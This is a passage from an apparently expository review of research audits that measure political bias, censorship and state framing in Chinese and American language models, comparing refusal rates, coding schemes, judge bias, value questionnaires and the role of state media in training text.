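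The results behind this average varied widely between companies. Asking for help to organise others raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but lowered them by 2 for DeepSeek. The extra caution about organising was therefore not shared by all the Chinese models, and it also appeared in the American models, where refusals rose by 14.5 points.

### Why the overall gap depended on the panel

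Liu and colleagues also compared the two countries' models on 58 requests for help with political abuses, such as election manipulation, each matched to an equally harmful request without political content. The Chinese models refused 88.8 per cent of the political requests and the American ones 64.7 per cent. For the non-political requests, the rates were 100 per cent for the Chinese models and 94.3 per cent for the American ones. The gap between countries was thus 24.1 points on political requests and 5.7 on the others, which suggests that specifically political caution accounts for 18.4 points of the political gap.

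But the 18.4-point difference depends heavily on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which refused only 20.7 per cent of the political requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly 90 per cent, about as many as the Chinese models. Without Gemini, the difference falls to about 7 points, and without both Gemini and GPT-4o it falls to −0.9. The researchers also divided the eight models into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. About a quarter of these divisions produced a difference at least as large as the real one, so the result could easily be due to chance.

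An overall gap compares each country's models with whichever foreign models the auditor included. The experiment with changed city names first compares each model with itself. Every Chinese model showed a difference of at least 37 points, so the choice of Chinese models affects the size of their average difference but not its direction.

### Answers that substitute an official position

The refusal rate can fall without the user getting more help. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' extra refusals of requests about China fell from 62 to 18 points. But 22 per cent of the answers in Chinese hedged or redirected the user and gave only partial help, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting these answers as failures to help raised the gap in Chinese to 32 points, so counting only refusals would have missed almost half of it.

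An answer can also look complete but give a government's position instead of the requested information, and a count of refusals would miss it. In April 2026, CEIAS tested for this by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on subjects ranging from cuisine to human rights. Claude scored each answer from 0 (no irrelevant mention of China) to 3 (the answer barely addresses the country and resembles official Chinese rhetoric). When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then praised China's policies under the Communist Party.

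The next table gives the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most sensitive subjects.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% |

The subject of a question mattered more than the country it concerned, and results were similar for friendly and rival states. Questions about food, geography and education rarely caused problems, except when they were about Taiwan. CEIAS found official framing or censorship in 81 per cent of the 160 answers about Taiwan. In one, Qwen answered a question about the national cuisine by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China.

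CEIAS tested only Chinese models, so its percentages don't measure the effect of origin. Still, the English figures probably reflect the models' origin to a large extent, because American models are unlikely to praise the Communist Party in an answer about Australia. The rise in Mandarin is harder to interpret, since American models also become more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese. CEIAS also ran the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts. Some hosts may add their own instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the behaviour comes from the models' weights.

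*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) includes an American model for comparison. Human reviewers coded 128 answers that four small models gave to accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. An answer could receive several codes, so the rows add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal | False facts |
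|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (China) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (China) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B (China) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (US) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

GLM gave by far the most accurate answers of the four models, yet counting only refusals would make it look the most censored. Qwen never refused and almost always answered with propaganda. The American model, Phi, evaded more often than any of the Chinese models, so evasion alone is poor evidence of Chinese origin. The percentages are rough because they are based on 32 answers per model, but the differences between 0, 78 and 94 per cent are too large for that to matter much.

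Frank also found signs that official framing is replacing refusal in newer Qwen models. On 16 questions in Chinese, refusals rose from 6 per cent in Qwen2.5 to 25 per cent in Qwen3, then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, while a judging model's score for official framing rose from 4.33 to the maximum of 5. Qwen is only one company's model family, but *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* reports a similar shift in models that interpret images. Chinese rules give developers a reason to prefer framing to refusal. According to CEIAS, a model passes the official test on sensitive questions if it refuses or answers within approved limits, but it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions.

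### How to code the answers

A single label per answer loses most of these distinctions. Frank's reviewers judged each property separately, and an auditor can do the same with a scheme like this one. The examples are invented replies to a question about who Liu Xiaobo was.

| Code | What the coder checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The reply declines to answer | "I can't discuss this person." |
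| Deflection | The reply changes the subject or sends the user elsewhere | "China has many great writers." |
| Official framing | The reply presents a government's position as settled fact | "He was a criminal who endangered the state." |
| Factual error | The reply contains a false statement | "He was a Japanese physicist." |
| Omission | The reply lacks a fact from a list drawn up in advance | It mentions his books but not his imprisonment |

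The code for official framing has to cover every government. If coders look only for the Chinese government's positions, an American model that repeats the State Department's view of a dispute will count as neutral, and the coding itself will produce part of the measured gap between Chinese and American models.

Noels and colleagues divide refusals into error messages, canned refusals that recur word for word, and refusals that the model generates. Error messages and canned refusals suggest a filter in the service, while generated refusals probably come from training. A generated refusal may also correctly state that the model lacks information about the person in the prompt. Naseh and colleagues also separate "global" censorship, which models from all developers share, from "local" censorship, which only the model under test shows.

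Omission is the hardest property to code because someone has to decide what a complete answer contains. Noels and colleagues counted an accusation or a piece of praise as missing if at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned it and the model in question did not. They warn that their mostly Western panel may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. The method also works poorly where models disagree. Only nine of 57 figures born in China had any accusation or praise that 80 per cent of the models mentioned. A list of key facts for each question, like the one Pan and Xu used to measure accuracy, avoids this dependence on the panel, though the auditor then has to justify what is on the list.

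Two coders should label the same sample independently. Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when a code is rare, so researchers report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If both coders mark 10 per cent of answers as evasive at random, they will still agree on 82 per cent, so an observed agreement of 91 per cent gives a κ of only 0.5. Frank's two reviewers reached a κ of 1.0 for refusal, 0.79 for propaganda and 0.40 for evasion. Refusals are thus the easiest behaviour to measure reliably, which may be why so many audits measure only refusals.

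### When the judge also has a country of origin

A language model used to code the answers also has a country of origin, and may code them as if its developer's political views were neutral. For example, an American model might label any friendly remark about China as official framing, while a Chinese model might fail to flag an official slogan.

How this distorts a comparison depends on whether the judge's error rates differ between the two countries' models. Let p be the true share of answers with official framing, s the share of these that the judge detects, and f the share of the remaining answers that it flags by mistake. The judge flags a share s·p + f(1 − p) of all answers. If s and f are the same for both countries' models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f, so it shrinks but keeps its direction. If f differs, the judge can create a gap where none exists. Suppose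 the true share is 20 per cent in both groups and s is 0.9, but the judge wrongly flags 25 per cent of the Chinese models' other answers and 5 per cent of the American models'. It will then flag 38 per cent of all the Chinese models' answers and 22 per cent of the American models'.

Mistakes of this kind are common. Frank examined 96 answers, most of them from experimentally altered models. Gemini marked 43 as evasive in the interest of the Chinese Communist Party. A human reviewer agreed on 14 of these and considered most of the others partly factual, vague or accurate. Claude Haiku also found about twice as many evasive answers as the human did. Both judges are American models, so the result can't show whether a Chinese judge would have made fewer or different mistakes.

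Abboud and colleagues compared judges from two countries by having Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, each score every pair of answers. GLM's average scores for countries in conflict or tension were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher on the 15-point scale, but the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. They also supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Hiding the countries' names hardly changed Claude's scores. An auditor can therefore put some trust in a ranking from a single judge, but shouldn't compare scores from different judges.

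This is less reassuring for a code such as official framing, because the judges in that experiment only had to decide whether two answers treated two countries alike, not which description of Taiwan is neutral. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of models that rate images, also suggests that a judge's origin matters little. Chinese models' ratings leaned slightly more towards Chinese people's ratings than American models' did, but differences between the images explained far more of the variation. Rating images is much less politically charged, however, so the effect could be larger in an audit.

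The best protection is to have people code a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should have equal numbers of answers from each country's models and in each language, so that the auditor can estimate s and f separately for each group and correct the reported shares. Using one Chinese and one American judge is cheaper and shows where they disagree, but it won't reveal mistakes that both make. Frank tried 20 models as judges and found that some refused to classify answers about subjects sensitive in China. An auditor who uses such a judge has a second set of missing data, and can apply the same bounds by counting every unclassified answer first as official framing and then as free of it.

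## General moral values and state-sensitive issues: why audits disagree

Chinese models answered value questionnaires much as American models did, but another audit found that, in disputes between the United States and China, models leaned towards the country where they were developed. Both findings can be true because the audits measured different things. The questionnaires ask about matters such as divorce, fairness and loyalty, while the disputes concern the actions and claims of particular states.

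The findings also rest on different comparisons. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) distinguish absolute bias, which compares one model's ratings of different leaders, from relative bias, which compares different models' ratings of the same leader. DeepSeek's model rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping, but it also rated Xi higher than three Western models did. The finding that Chinese models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people is an absolute result, and only relative results can show whether a model's origin affects its answers.

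### Twenty models and two questionnaires

Haslett and colleagues gave each model both questionnaires in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona. They ran each of the 55 items 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and persona, for a total of 6,600 questions per model. The human answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

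The researchers standardised each respondent's answers, then compared a model's list of answers, a, with a person's list, b:

similarity = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

This is the cosine similarity. Because standardised answers average zero, it equals the correlation between the two lists. Suppose a model rates how justifiable divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are, and gives them 7, 4 and 1. A person who answers 10, 7 and 4 has a similarity of 1 with the model, although she rates each of them three points higher. A person who answers 4, 7 and 1 has a similarity of 0.5.

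To separate the effects of nationality and origin, Haslett and colleagues fitted the equation

similarity = β_0 + β_1 N + β_2 O + β_3 N O

where N is 0.5 for Chinese people and −0.5 for Americans, and O is 0.5 for Chinese models and −0.5 for American ones. A model's similarity to Chinese people minus its similarity to Americans is therefore β_1 + β_3 O. On the World Values Survey items, β_1 was −0.30 and β_3 was 0.03, which gives −0.285 for Chinese models and −0.315 for American ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models were about 0.18 closer to Americans, and β_3 was indistinguishable from zero.

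Language can't explain the 0.03 difference, because models from both countries answered in the same language in each comparison. The researchers compared Chinese people with the models' Chinese answers, and Americans with the models' English answers.

When they varied language and persona separately, origin had a smaller effect than either. On the World Values Survey items, similarity was 0.042 higher when the prompt's language matched the person's nationality, 0.038 higher when the persona did and 0.008 higher when the model's origin did. Together, a Chinese prompt, persona and developer would narrow a gap of 0.30 by only about 0.09.

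Haslett and colleagues also recalculated the similarities without particular items to find out what brings the models close to Americans. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the care statements contributed most. Models and Americans rated them highest of the six moral concerns, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Removing them shrank the gap between the models' similarity to Americans and their similarity to Chinese participants by 0.056, or about a third. Removing the authority statements widened the gap by 0.028, and removing the loyalty statements widened it by 0.015. Models from both countries were thus relatively closer to Chinese participants on authority and loyalty, the two concerns one would most expect a state to influence.

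On the World Values Survey, the items on homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and illicitly taking government benefits contributed most to the gap, but removing any one of them narrowed it by no more than about a tenth. Only the answers on homosexuality differed detectably by model origin. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is the opposite of what Chinese opinion would suggest.

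The small origin effect is less certain than its p-value suggests. The regression treats each of about 77,000 person-model pairs as a separate observation, but only 15 models, eight Chinese and seven American, provide evidence about origin. The main comparison excludes five other models because each refused at least one World Values Survey item in all 20 runs. Two of the five, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, were also missing from the analysis with personas, so the evidence that these two resemble Americans comes only from the moral questionnaire.

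The choice of items limits the conclusion more than the exclusions do. None of the 19 items mentions China or its government or covers political regimes. A developer could have trained a model to defend all of China's official positions on Taiwan without changing any answers in this part of the audit.

### National averages as benchmarks

A profile's similarity to individuals depends on how much they agree with one another, so the average Chinese profile on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire could be closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Suppose both countries have the same average profile, but that profile accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in each American's answers and 16 per cent in each Chinese person's. A model that reproduces the profile exactly will have an average similarity of √0.36, or 0.6, to Americans and √0.16, or 0.4, to Chinese people, so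 it will look closer to Americans even though it matches both national averages.

Haslett and colleagues checked for this by measuring the same gap for the average Chinese profile. All 20 models showed a substantially larger gap than that profile did, so disagreement among Chinese respondents can't explain all of it, though it may explain part of the 0.18. On the World Values Survey items, the average Chinese profile was closer to Chinese people, as expected, which makes the result on those items easier to interpret.

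A national average also hides which people in a country a model resembles. Wightman and colleagues found that ten models, all prompted in English, agreed more with Europeans who were better educated, better off and less religious. The largest gap in agreement between social groups was 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1, between Protestants and Muslims. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger, at 0.090. Differences between countries hardly changed when the researchers weighted each national sample to have the same social composition, so nationality matters apart from social composition. But country and social characteristics together explained only 28 to 43 per cent of the variation in how well a model matched individual respondents.

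Nationality mattered more for some questions than for others. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country alone explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values than on the full set, which covers issues such as European unification, climate change and gay rights. National averages are therefore better benchmarks for concrete political questions than for basic values, on which people in the same country differ widely.

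Chinese and American models might therefore resemble educated, prosperous and secular people in both countries more than they resemble Americans in general. The European data can't settle this, but an auditor could test it by dividing the Chinese and American respondents to the World Values Survey by education. If the models were closer to Chinese graduates than to Americans without a degree, it would be misleading to call their values American.

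Wightman and colleagues' results also show that companies from the same country can differ more than companies from different countries. On the questions that every model answered, the two DeepSeek models scored 0.61 for agreement with respondents, which places them between the models of two American companies, OpenAI (0.58 and 0.59) and Anthropic (0.70 to 0.75).

Part of this spread may come from response style. The score for one question is 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R, where a_p and a_m are the person's and the model's answers and R is the number of options. If people's answers are evenly distributed over a five-point scale, a model that answers 3 scores 0.76 on average and one that answers 5 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score, often chose the midpoint.

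### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in January 2026, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. Six of the models were American, four Chinese, three Russian, two from the Gulf, and four from Europe and Israel.

The researchers first gave each model a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description, attributed to "someone", and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported and collected 307,307 descriptions with ratings. They kept 257,417 after removing refusals, descriptions that did not match Wikipedia, and people whom too few models could describe.

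They then had GPT-4 tag each person with political positions, based on the person's English Wikipedia summary. With the 61 tags, they could average a model's ratings of everyone who shared a position, such as support for the European Union. The largest component explained 54.7 per cent of the variation in these averages and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The next explained 11.3 per cent and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order.

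Chinese models were more critical of China's opponents than models from other regions were. Western models were more positive about people known for supporting equality, minorities and human rights. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a news report by Dolan (2026), the study's co-author Tijl De Bie says such effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

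American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This is the most striking contrast, but also the hardest to attribute to origin, because the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese. Lim and Röttger's data show that language can account for more than half of a gap measured this way.

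The regional averages have a milder version of the same problem. The study lists only Chinese and English for three of the four Chinese models, whereas four of the six American models answered in all six languages. Chinese-language answers therefore count for more in the Chinese average than in the Western one.

The regional scores are also relative to one another, because the researchers subtracted the four-region average from each. Suppose Western, Chinese and Russian models all rate supporters of equality at 0.70 and Arab models rate them at 0.50. The average is 0.65, so the first three regions each score +0.05 and the Arab region scores −0.15. A reader who looked only at the Chinese score would take it for a Chinese preference, although it results entirely from the Arab models' lower rating.

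Models from the same country differed considerably. Among American models prompted in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan were furthest apart on whether they favoured the United States and Europe or China and Russia, with Wenxiaoyan more favourable to China. Baidu aims Wenxiaoyan at the domestic market and runs it on its ERNIE model. Haslett and colleagues excluded five models, including a later ERNIE model, from their main World Values Survey comparison. That comparison may therefore lack the kind of Chinese model most likely to differ from American ones, although their analysis with personas included ERNIE.

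Asking a model to describe people avoids several weaknesses of questionnaires. The model writes the kind of text that users ask for and doesn't have to state an opinion or pick from a list. The researchers also don't need to decide beforehand which political dimensions matter. When they tried adding a question about the person's morality, models often refused to answer.

The method's scores are also hard to interpret, because a flattering description may reflect approval, a selective choice of facts or an admirable life. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* called the score a "moral assessment" in its preprint and "sentiment" in its published version. The newer term is safer, because a description can make a general's career sound impressive without endorsing what he did.

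Each model also judges its own text, so a high score can mean that it wrote a favourable description or that it rates descriptions generously. Having every model rate every other model's texts could separate the two, but the researchers rejected this option as too costly and too complicated to analyse. Finally, removing refusals can hide political caution. When GigaChat, a Russian model, was asked in Russian to rate its description of Alexei Navalny, it replied that it didn't like changing the subject, and the researchers excluded the answer.

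### Ratings of leaders

In March 2025, Chang and colleagues directly asked GPT-4o, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek to rate six leaders and ten countries and organisations on a scale from 1 to 5. They requested all 72 ratings in one prompt, so a model could compare the leaders as it answered.

All four models rated Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek differed from the others on Xi, rating him favourably on domestic policy and international relations and slightly below neutral on human rights. It also rated China and Russia higher than the other models did, although the two countries came last in its ranking and Taiwan and Japan came first.

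When the researchers repeated the questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China rose. GPT-4o's ratings changed in similar ways, but it still rated Xi much lower than DeepSeek did.

DeepSeek's reasoning text suggests that the model was trained specifically on this subject. The text mentioned a need to avoid commentary on Xi's domestic policies, and the answer that followed included the sentence "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". A general tendency to favor political leaders is unlikely to produce this wording.

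The other models showed no such preference for their own country's leader. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Both American models favoured Biden over Trump, which shows why "pro-American" is hard to define when the country's two main parties disagree. The study collected 1,200 to 10,000 answers per model but included only one Chinese and one French model.

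### Two kinds of framing in the same answers

In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) checked the same answers for Chinese state propaganda and for negative portrayals of the United States, and the model's origin mattered much more for one than for the other. They turned 1,200 news stories from a Taiwanese platform into general questions without names, places or dates. A story about layoffs at a particular factory, for example, could become a question about the effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered every question in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, and GPT-4o then judged each answer on both measures.

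| Share of answers flagged | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini-high | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, simplified Chinese | 6.8% | 4.8% | 2.0 |
| Propaganda, traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Propaganda, English | 0.1% | 0.2% | −0.1 |
| Anti-US framing, simplified Chinese | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Anti-US framing, traditional Chinese | 2.4% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Anti-US framing, English | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4 |

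How often the models produced propaganda depended mainly on language. The rate for the American model, o3-mini-high, rose by 4.7 percentage points from English to simplified Chinese, more than twice the difference between it and R1. That difference is also uncertain, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points at 1,200 answers per model. In a small check, a human annotator confirmed 80 per cent of the answers flagged as propaganda for R1 and 87 per cent for o3-mini-high. Correcting only for these false positives would reduce the difference to about 1.3 points.

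Anti-US framing also depended on the model's origin. None of the American model's answers were flagged for it in any language. In simplified Chinese, R1's rate was 24 per cent on domestic politics, 16 per cent on geopolitics and below 5 per cent on every other subject.

These figures don't show which country the imprint comes from. R1 may criticise the United States unusually often, or o3-mini-high may criticise it unusually rarely. The scoring had no category for American propaganda or anti-Chinese framing, and the judge came from the same company as the American model. Adding a French or Indian model and scoring criticism of both countries would help show which model is unusual.

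### Which pattern the audits support

The table compares the audits on the features that could explain their different conclusions.

| Audit | Construct | Languages | Answer format | Origin finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | Moral concerns and personal ethics | All models in English and Chinese | Number on a scale | No detectable effect on one questionnaire, a very small one on the other |
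| Wightman and colleagues | Social and political attitudes, basic values | English only | Number on a scale | DeepSeek between two American companies |
| *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* | Sentiment towards political figures | Up to six, in different mixes by region | Free text, rated by the same model | Chinese models more critical of China's opponents, with wide differences within countries |
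| Chang and colleagues | Favourability to leaders and countries | English for four models, Chinese for two | Number on a scale | DeepSeek more favourable to Xi, Putin, China and Russia |
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese propaganda | Both models in English and two Chinese scripts | Free text, rated by GPT-4o | Small gap in Chinese, none in English |
| Huang and colleagues | Anti-US framing | Both models in English and two Chinese scripts | Free text, rated by GPT-4o | Clear gap in Chinese, almost none in English |

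Chinese origin makes little difference to a model's general values and more to how it treats China, its leaders and its rivals. NIST's finding on DeepSeek and Communist Party narratives fits this pattern. But the audits also differ in models, dates and formats, so the table can't prove that they disagree because they measure different things. The effect sizes aren't directly comparable either, since a correlation of 0.03 and a gap of five percentage points are on different scales.

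Answer format probably doesn't explain why the audits disagree, because Chang and colleagues used rating scales, as the questionnaire audits did, and still found a difference on Xi. Audits that kept the models and format fixed while changing the subject provide better evidence. Pan and Xu's refusal rates, Lim and Röttger's writing tasks and *IssueBench* all showed the widest gaps on subjects sensitive in China.

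*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* found that the most prominent regional difference was between Arab models and those from all other regions. This difference concerned equality, human rights and multiculturalism rather than one government's positions, so a model's origin can affect its general values too. The lack of a large difference between Chinese and American models on such values may therefore be particular to those two countries, whose developers use similar data and methods.

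Size may account for some of the Arab models' distance, since both were fairly small, with 30 billion and 9 billion weights. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each Political Compass statement, and found that larger models consistently leaned further towards the libertarian left. The Arab models may therefore have looked more conservative than a large model from the same developers would.

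The pattern is also less regular in English. Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between the models in English, but Chang and colleagues still found DeepSeek more favourable to China. This may be because Chang and colleagues named the countries and leaders in their questions, while Huang and colleagues had removed all names. When a question names no country, the country a model writes about can change with the prompt's language, so an audit of state-sensitive issues that doesn't name the state may miss an imprint in English.

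These audits also don't establish how widely Chinese developers share the imprint. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the panels of Chang, Huang, Wightman and their colleagues, and the contrast between Qwen and Wenxiaoyan shows how much results can depend on which company is tested.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek favours China and its partners or authoritarian rulers in general, since it rated both Xi and Putin higher than the Western models did. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats the contrast between democratic and authoritarian leanings as a separate dimension of political bias. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could ask DeepSeek about authoritarian governments that are on bad terms with China. It should rate them higher than Western models do only if it favours authoritarian rule in general.

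## Where the imprint enters: training text or post-training

A model could acquire a leaning towards a government while it learns to predict text, or later, during post-training, when its developer turns it into an assistant. Two studies seem to disagree about which stage matters. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces such leanings to state-controlled media in the training text. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

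### What each route predicts

State media are usually free to read, and other websites copy them widely, so developers who train on web text will pick up text shaped by a state wherever they are based. The effect should be strongest when users write in that state's language, because a model's answers draw most on text in the language of the prompt.

A single company controls its models' post-training, so the effects should appear in that company's models, or in most of a country's models if the law pushes all developers toward similar choices. A habit learned in post-training, such as avoiding criticism of the government, should also carry over to other languages.

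| | State-shaped text on the web | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | All that train on the web | Those of one company or country |
| Prompt languages | Mostly the state's own | All |
| Base model | Already leans | Leans little or not at all |

Training text that every developer shares can't produce an origin imprint, since it affects Chinese and American models alike. But developers also select their text. Chinese companies must filter their training text under national rules and may use more Chinese material, so the two countries' base models could differ before post-training.

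The prediction about languages can also fail, because a company can post-train a model on political questions in Chinese only. This might explain why Kimi K2 Thinking censors heavily in Chinese and little in other languages. To find out how the imprint entered, an auditor therefore has to examine the training text or the base model as well as the finished assistant.

### State media in the training text

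Waight and colleagues started with two collections of Chinese articles that the state had written or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training data set of web pages, for five-word sequences that also appear in these articles. When two assistants checked pairs just above the threshold for a match, one saw signs of copying in 86 per cent of them and the other in 95 per cent.

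About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched about as often as the average document. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the copied text.

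The state media matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one, but this compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, state media still had 12 times as many matches.

Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models, so the researchers tested whether the models had memorised phrases typical of state media. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. They are unlikely to have guessed the endings, because the state media phrases had more possible endings than the common ones. The models had therefore almost certainly been trained on such text, but this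 doesn't show that the text affected their political answers.

### Adding state media to a model

Waight and colleagues ran the only experiment that changed the training text. They used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with very little Chinese in its original training. They trained separate copies further on scripted news, other news from state-controlled newspapers, or general Chinese web text without state passages. The two sets of news articles matched in broad topic, year and length. Every copy then received the same brief post-training on 6,706 general instructions in English.

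The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the one from a copy that had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the retrained copy's answer about half the time. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, it did so almost 80 per cent of the time. This percentage measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much.

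The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, though less so. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and only the rest can be due to the scripts. After 64,000 examples, answers from the copy trained on general web text still described China as autocratic, while answers from the copy trained on scripted news described it as a democracy.

The effect spread most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share characters with simplified Chinese, and was weaker in English, as expected if the imprint enters through training text. The researchers found the same general pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

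Translating the post-training instructions into Chinese reduced the effect of the added text. Post-training in a language can apparently weaken a leaning that came from text in that language, even if the instructions have little to do with politics. American developers post-train mostly in English, so their models' answers in Chinese may stay closer to the leanings of the Chinese training text.

The experiment exaggerates the role of state media in one respect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* explains that documents a model has seen recently influence it more, and in this experiment the Chinese text came last. Commercial models see state media mixed in with far more text, and then go through much heavier post-training. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of GPT or Claude.

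### From Chinese prompts to 37 countries

Waight and colleagues controlled only the language of the prompt in their audits of commercial models. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, with both answers translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China, compared with 52.8 per cent, close to chance, on questions about other countries.

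With AI judges and more models, the figure for China ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users typed into a chatbot or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits show that the prompt's language changes the answers. State media may be the reason, but that is still an inference, because Chinese writers might describe their country more warmly than foreigners do even if the press were free.

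The comparison of 37 countries is evidence against the objection that ordinary patriotism explains the Chinese result. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, and asked four models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The lower a country's score for press freedom, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the one in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the one in the national language was more critical. Ordinary patriotism should have made the Danish and Finnish answers more favourable too.

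This evidence is correlational. Only ten of the 37 countries are in the two lowest press-freedom categories, and some of them, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have languages with relatively little text on the web. Models might use official-sounding phrases in those languages regardless of press freedom. The researchers partly tested this by asking models about the United States in the same languages. They mostly found no similar link with press freedom, which makes a general tendency to flatter less likely.

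### What newer models add

The researchers have since repeated the audits. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

A panel of six AI judges has replaced the single judge for most models, and the researchers now leave out questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent of the questions in the cross-national audit and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent, so DeepSeek's result depends much more on which questions remain. The researchers have not repeated the training experiment on a current model, so the causal evidence still comes from the two older Llama models.

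DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows what a comparison between languages can miss. Its answer in Chinese was the more favourable one in only 59 per cent of comparisons, a small gap, because its English answers already praised China's political system. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i is judged more favourable than j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

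where s_i is the strength of model i. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out as the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. It would therefore win about 40 / 41, or 98 per cent, of comparisons with an average model.

The original study had a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99 per cent of the questions in both languages. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it rated its own answers, but bias in its judging is unlikely to be the only cause of such a lopsided result. A difference this large in English suggests that the cause is post-training or DeepSeek's own choice of training text. State media on the web can't explain it, because American developers train on the web too.

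### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent kept the training text fixed by comparing each base model with its own post-trained version. They tested seven pairs from seven companies, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their 79 scenario templates each have blanks for two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. They filled the blanks with 28 pairs of countries, in both orders, and varied whether the aggressor or the defender was named first.

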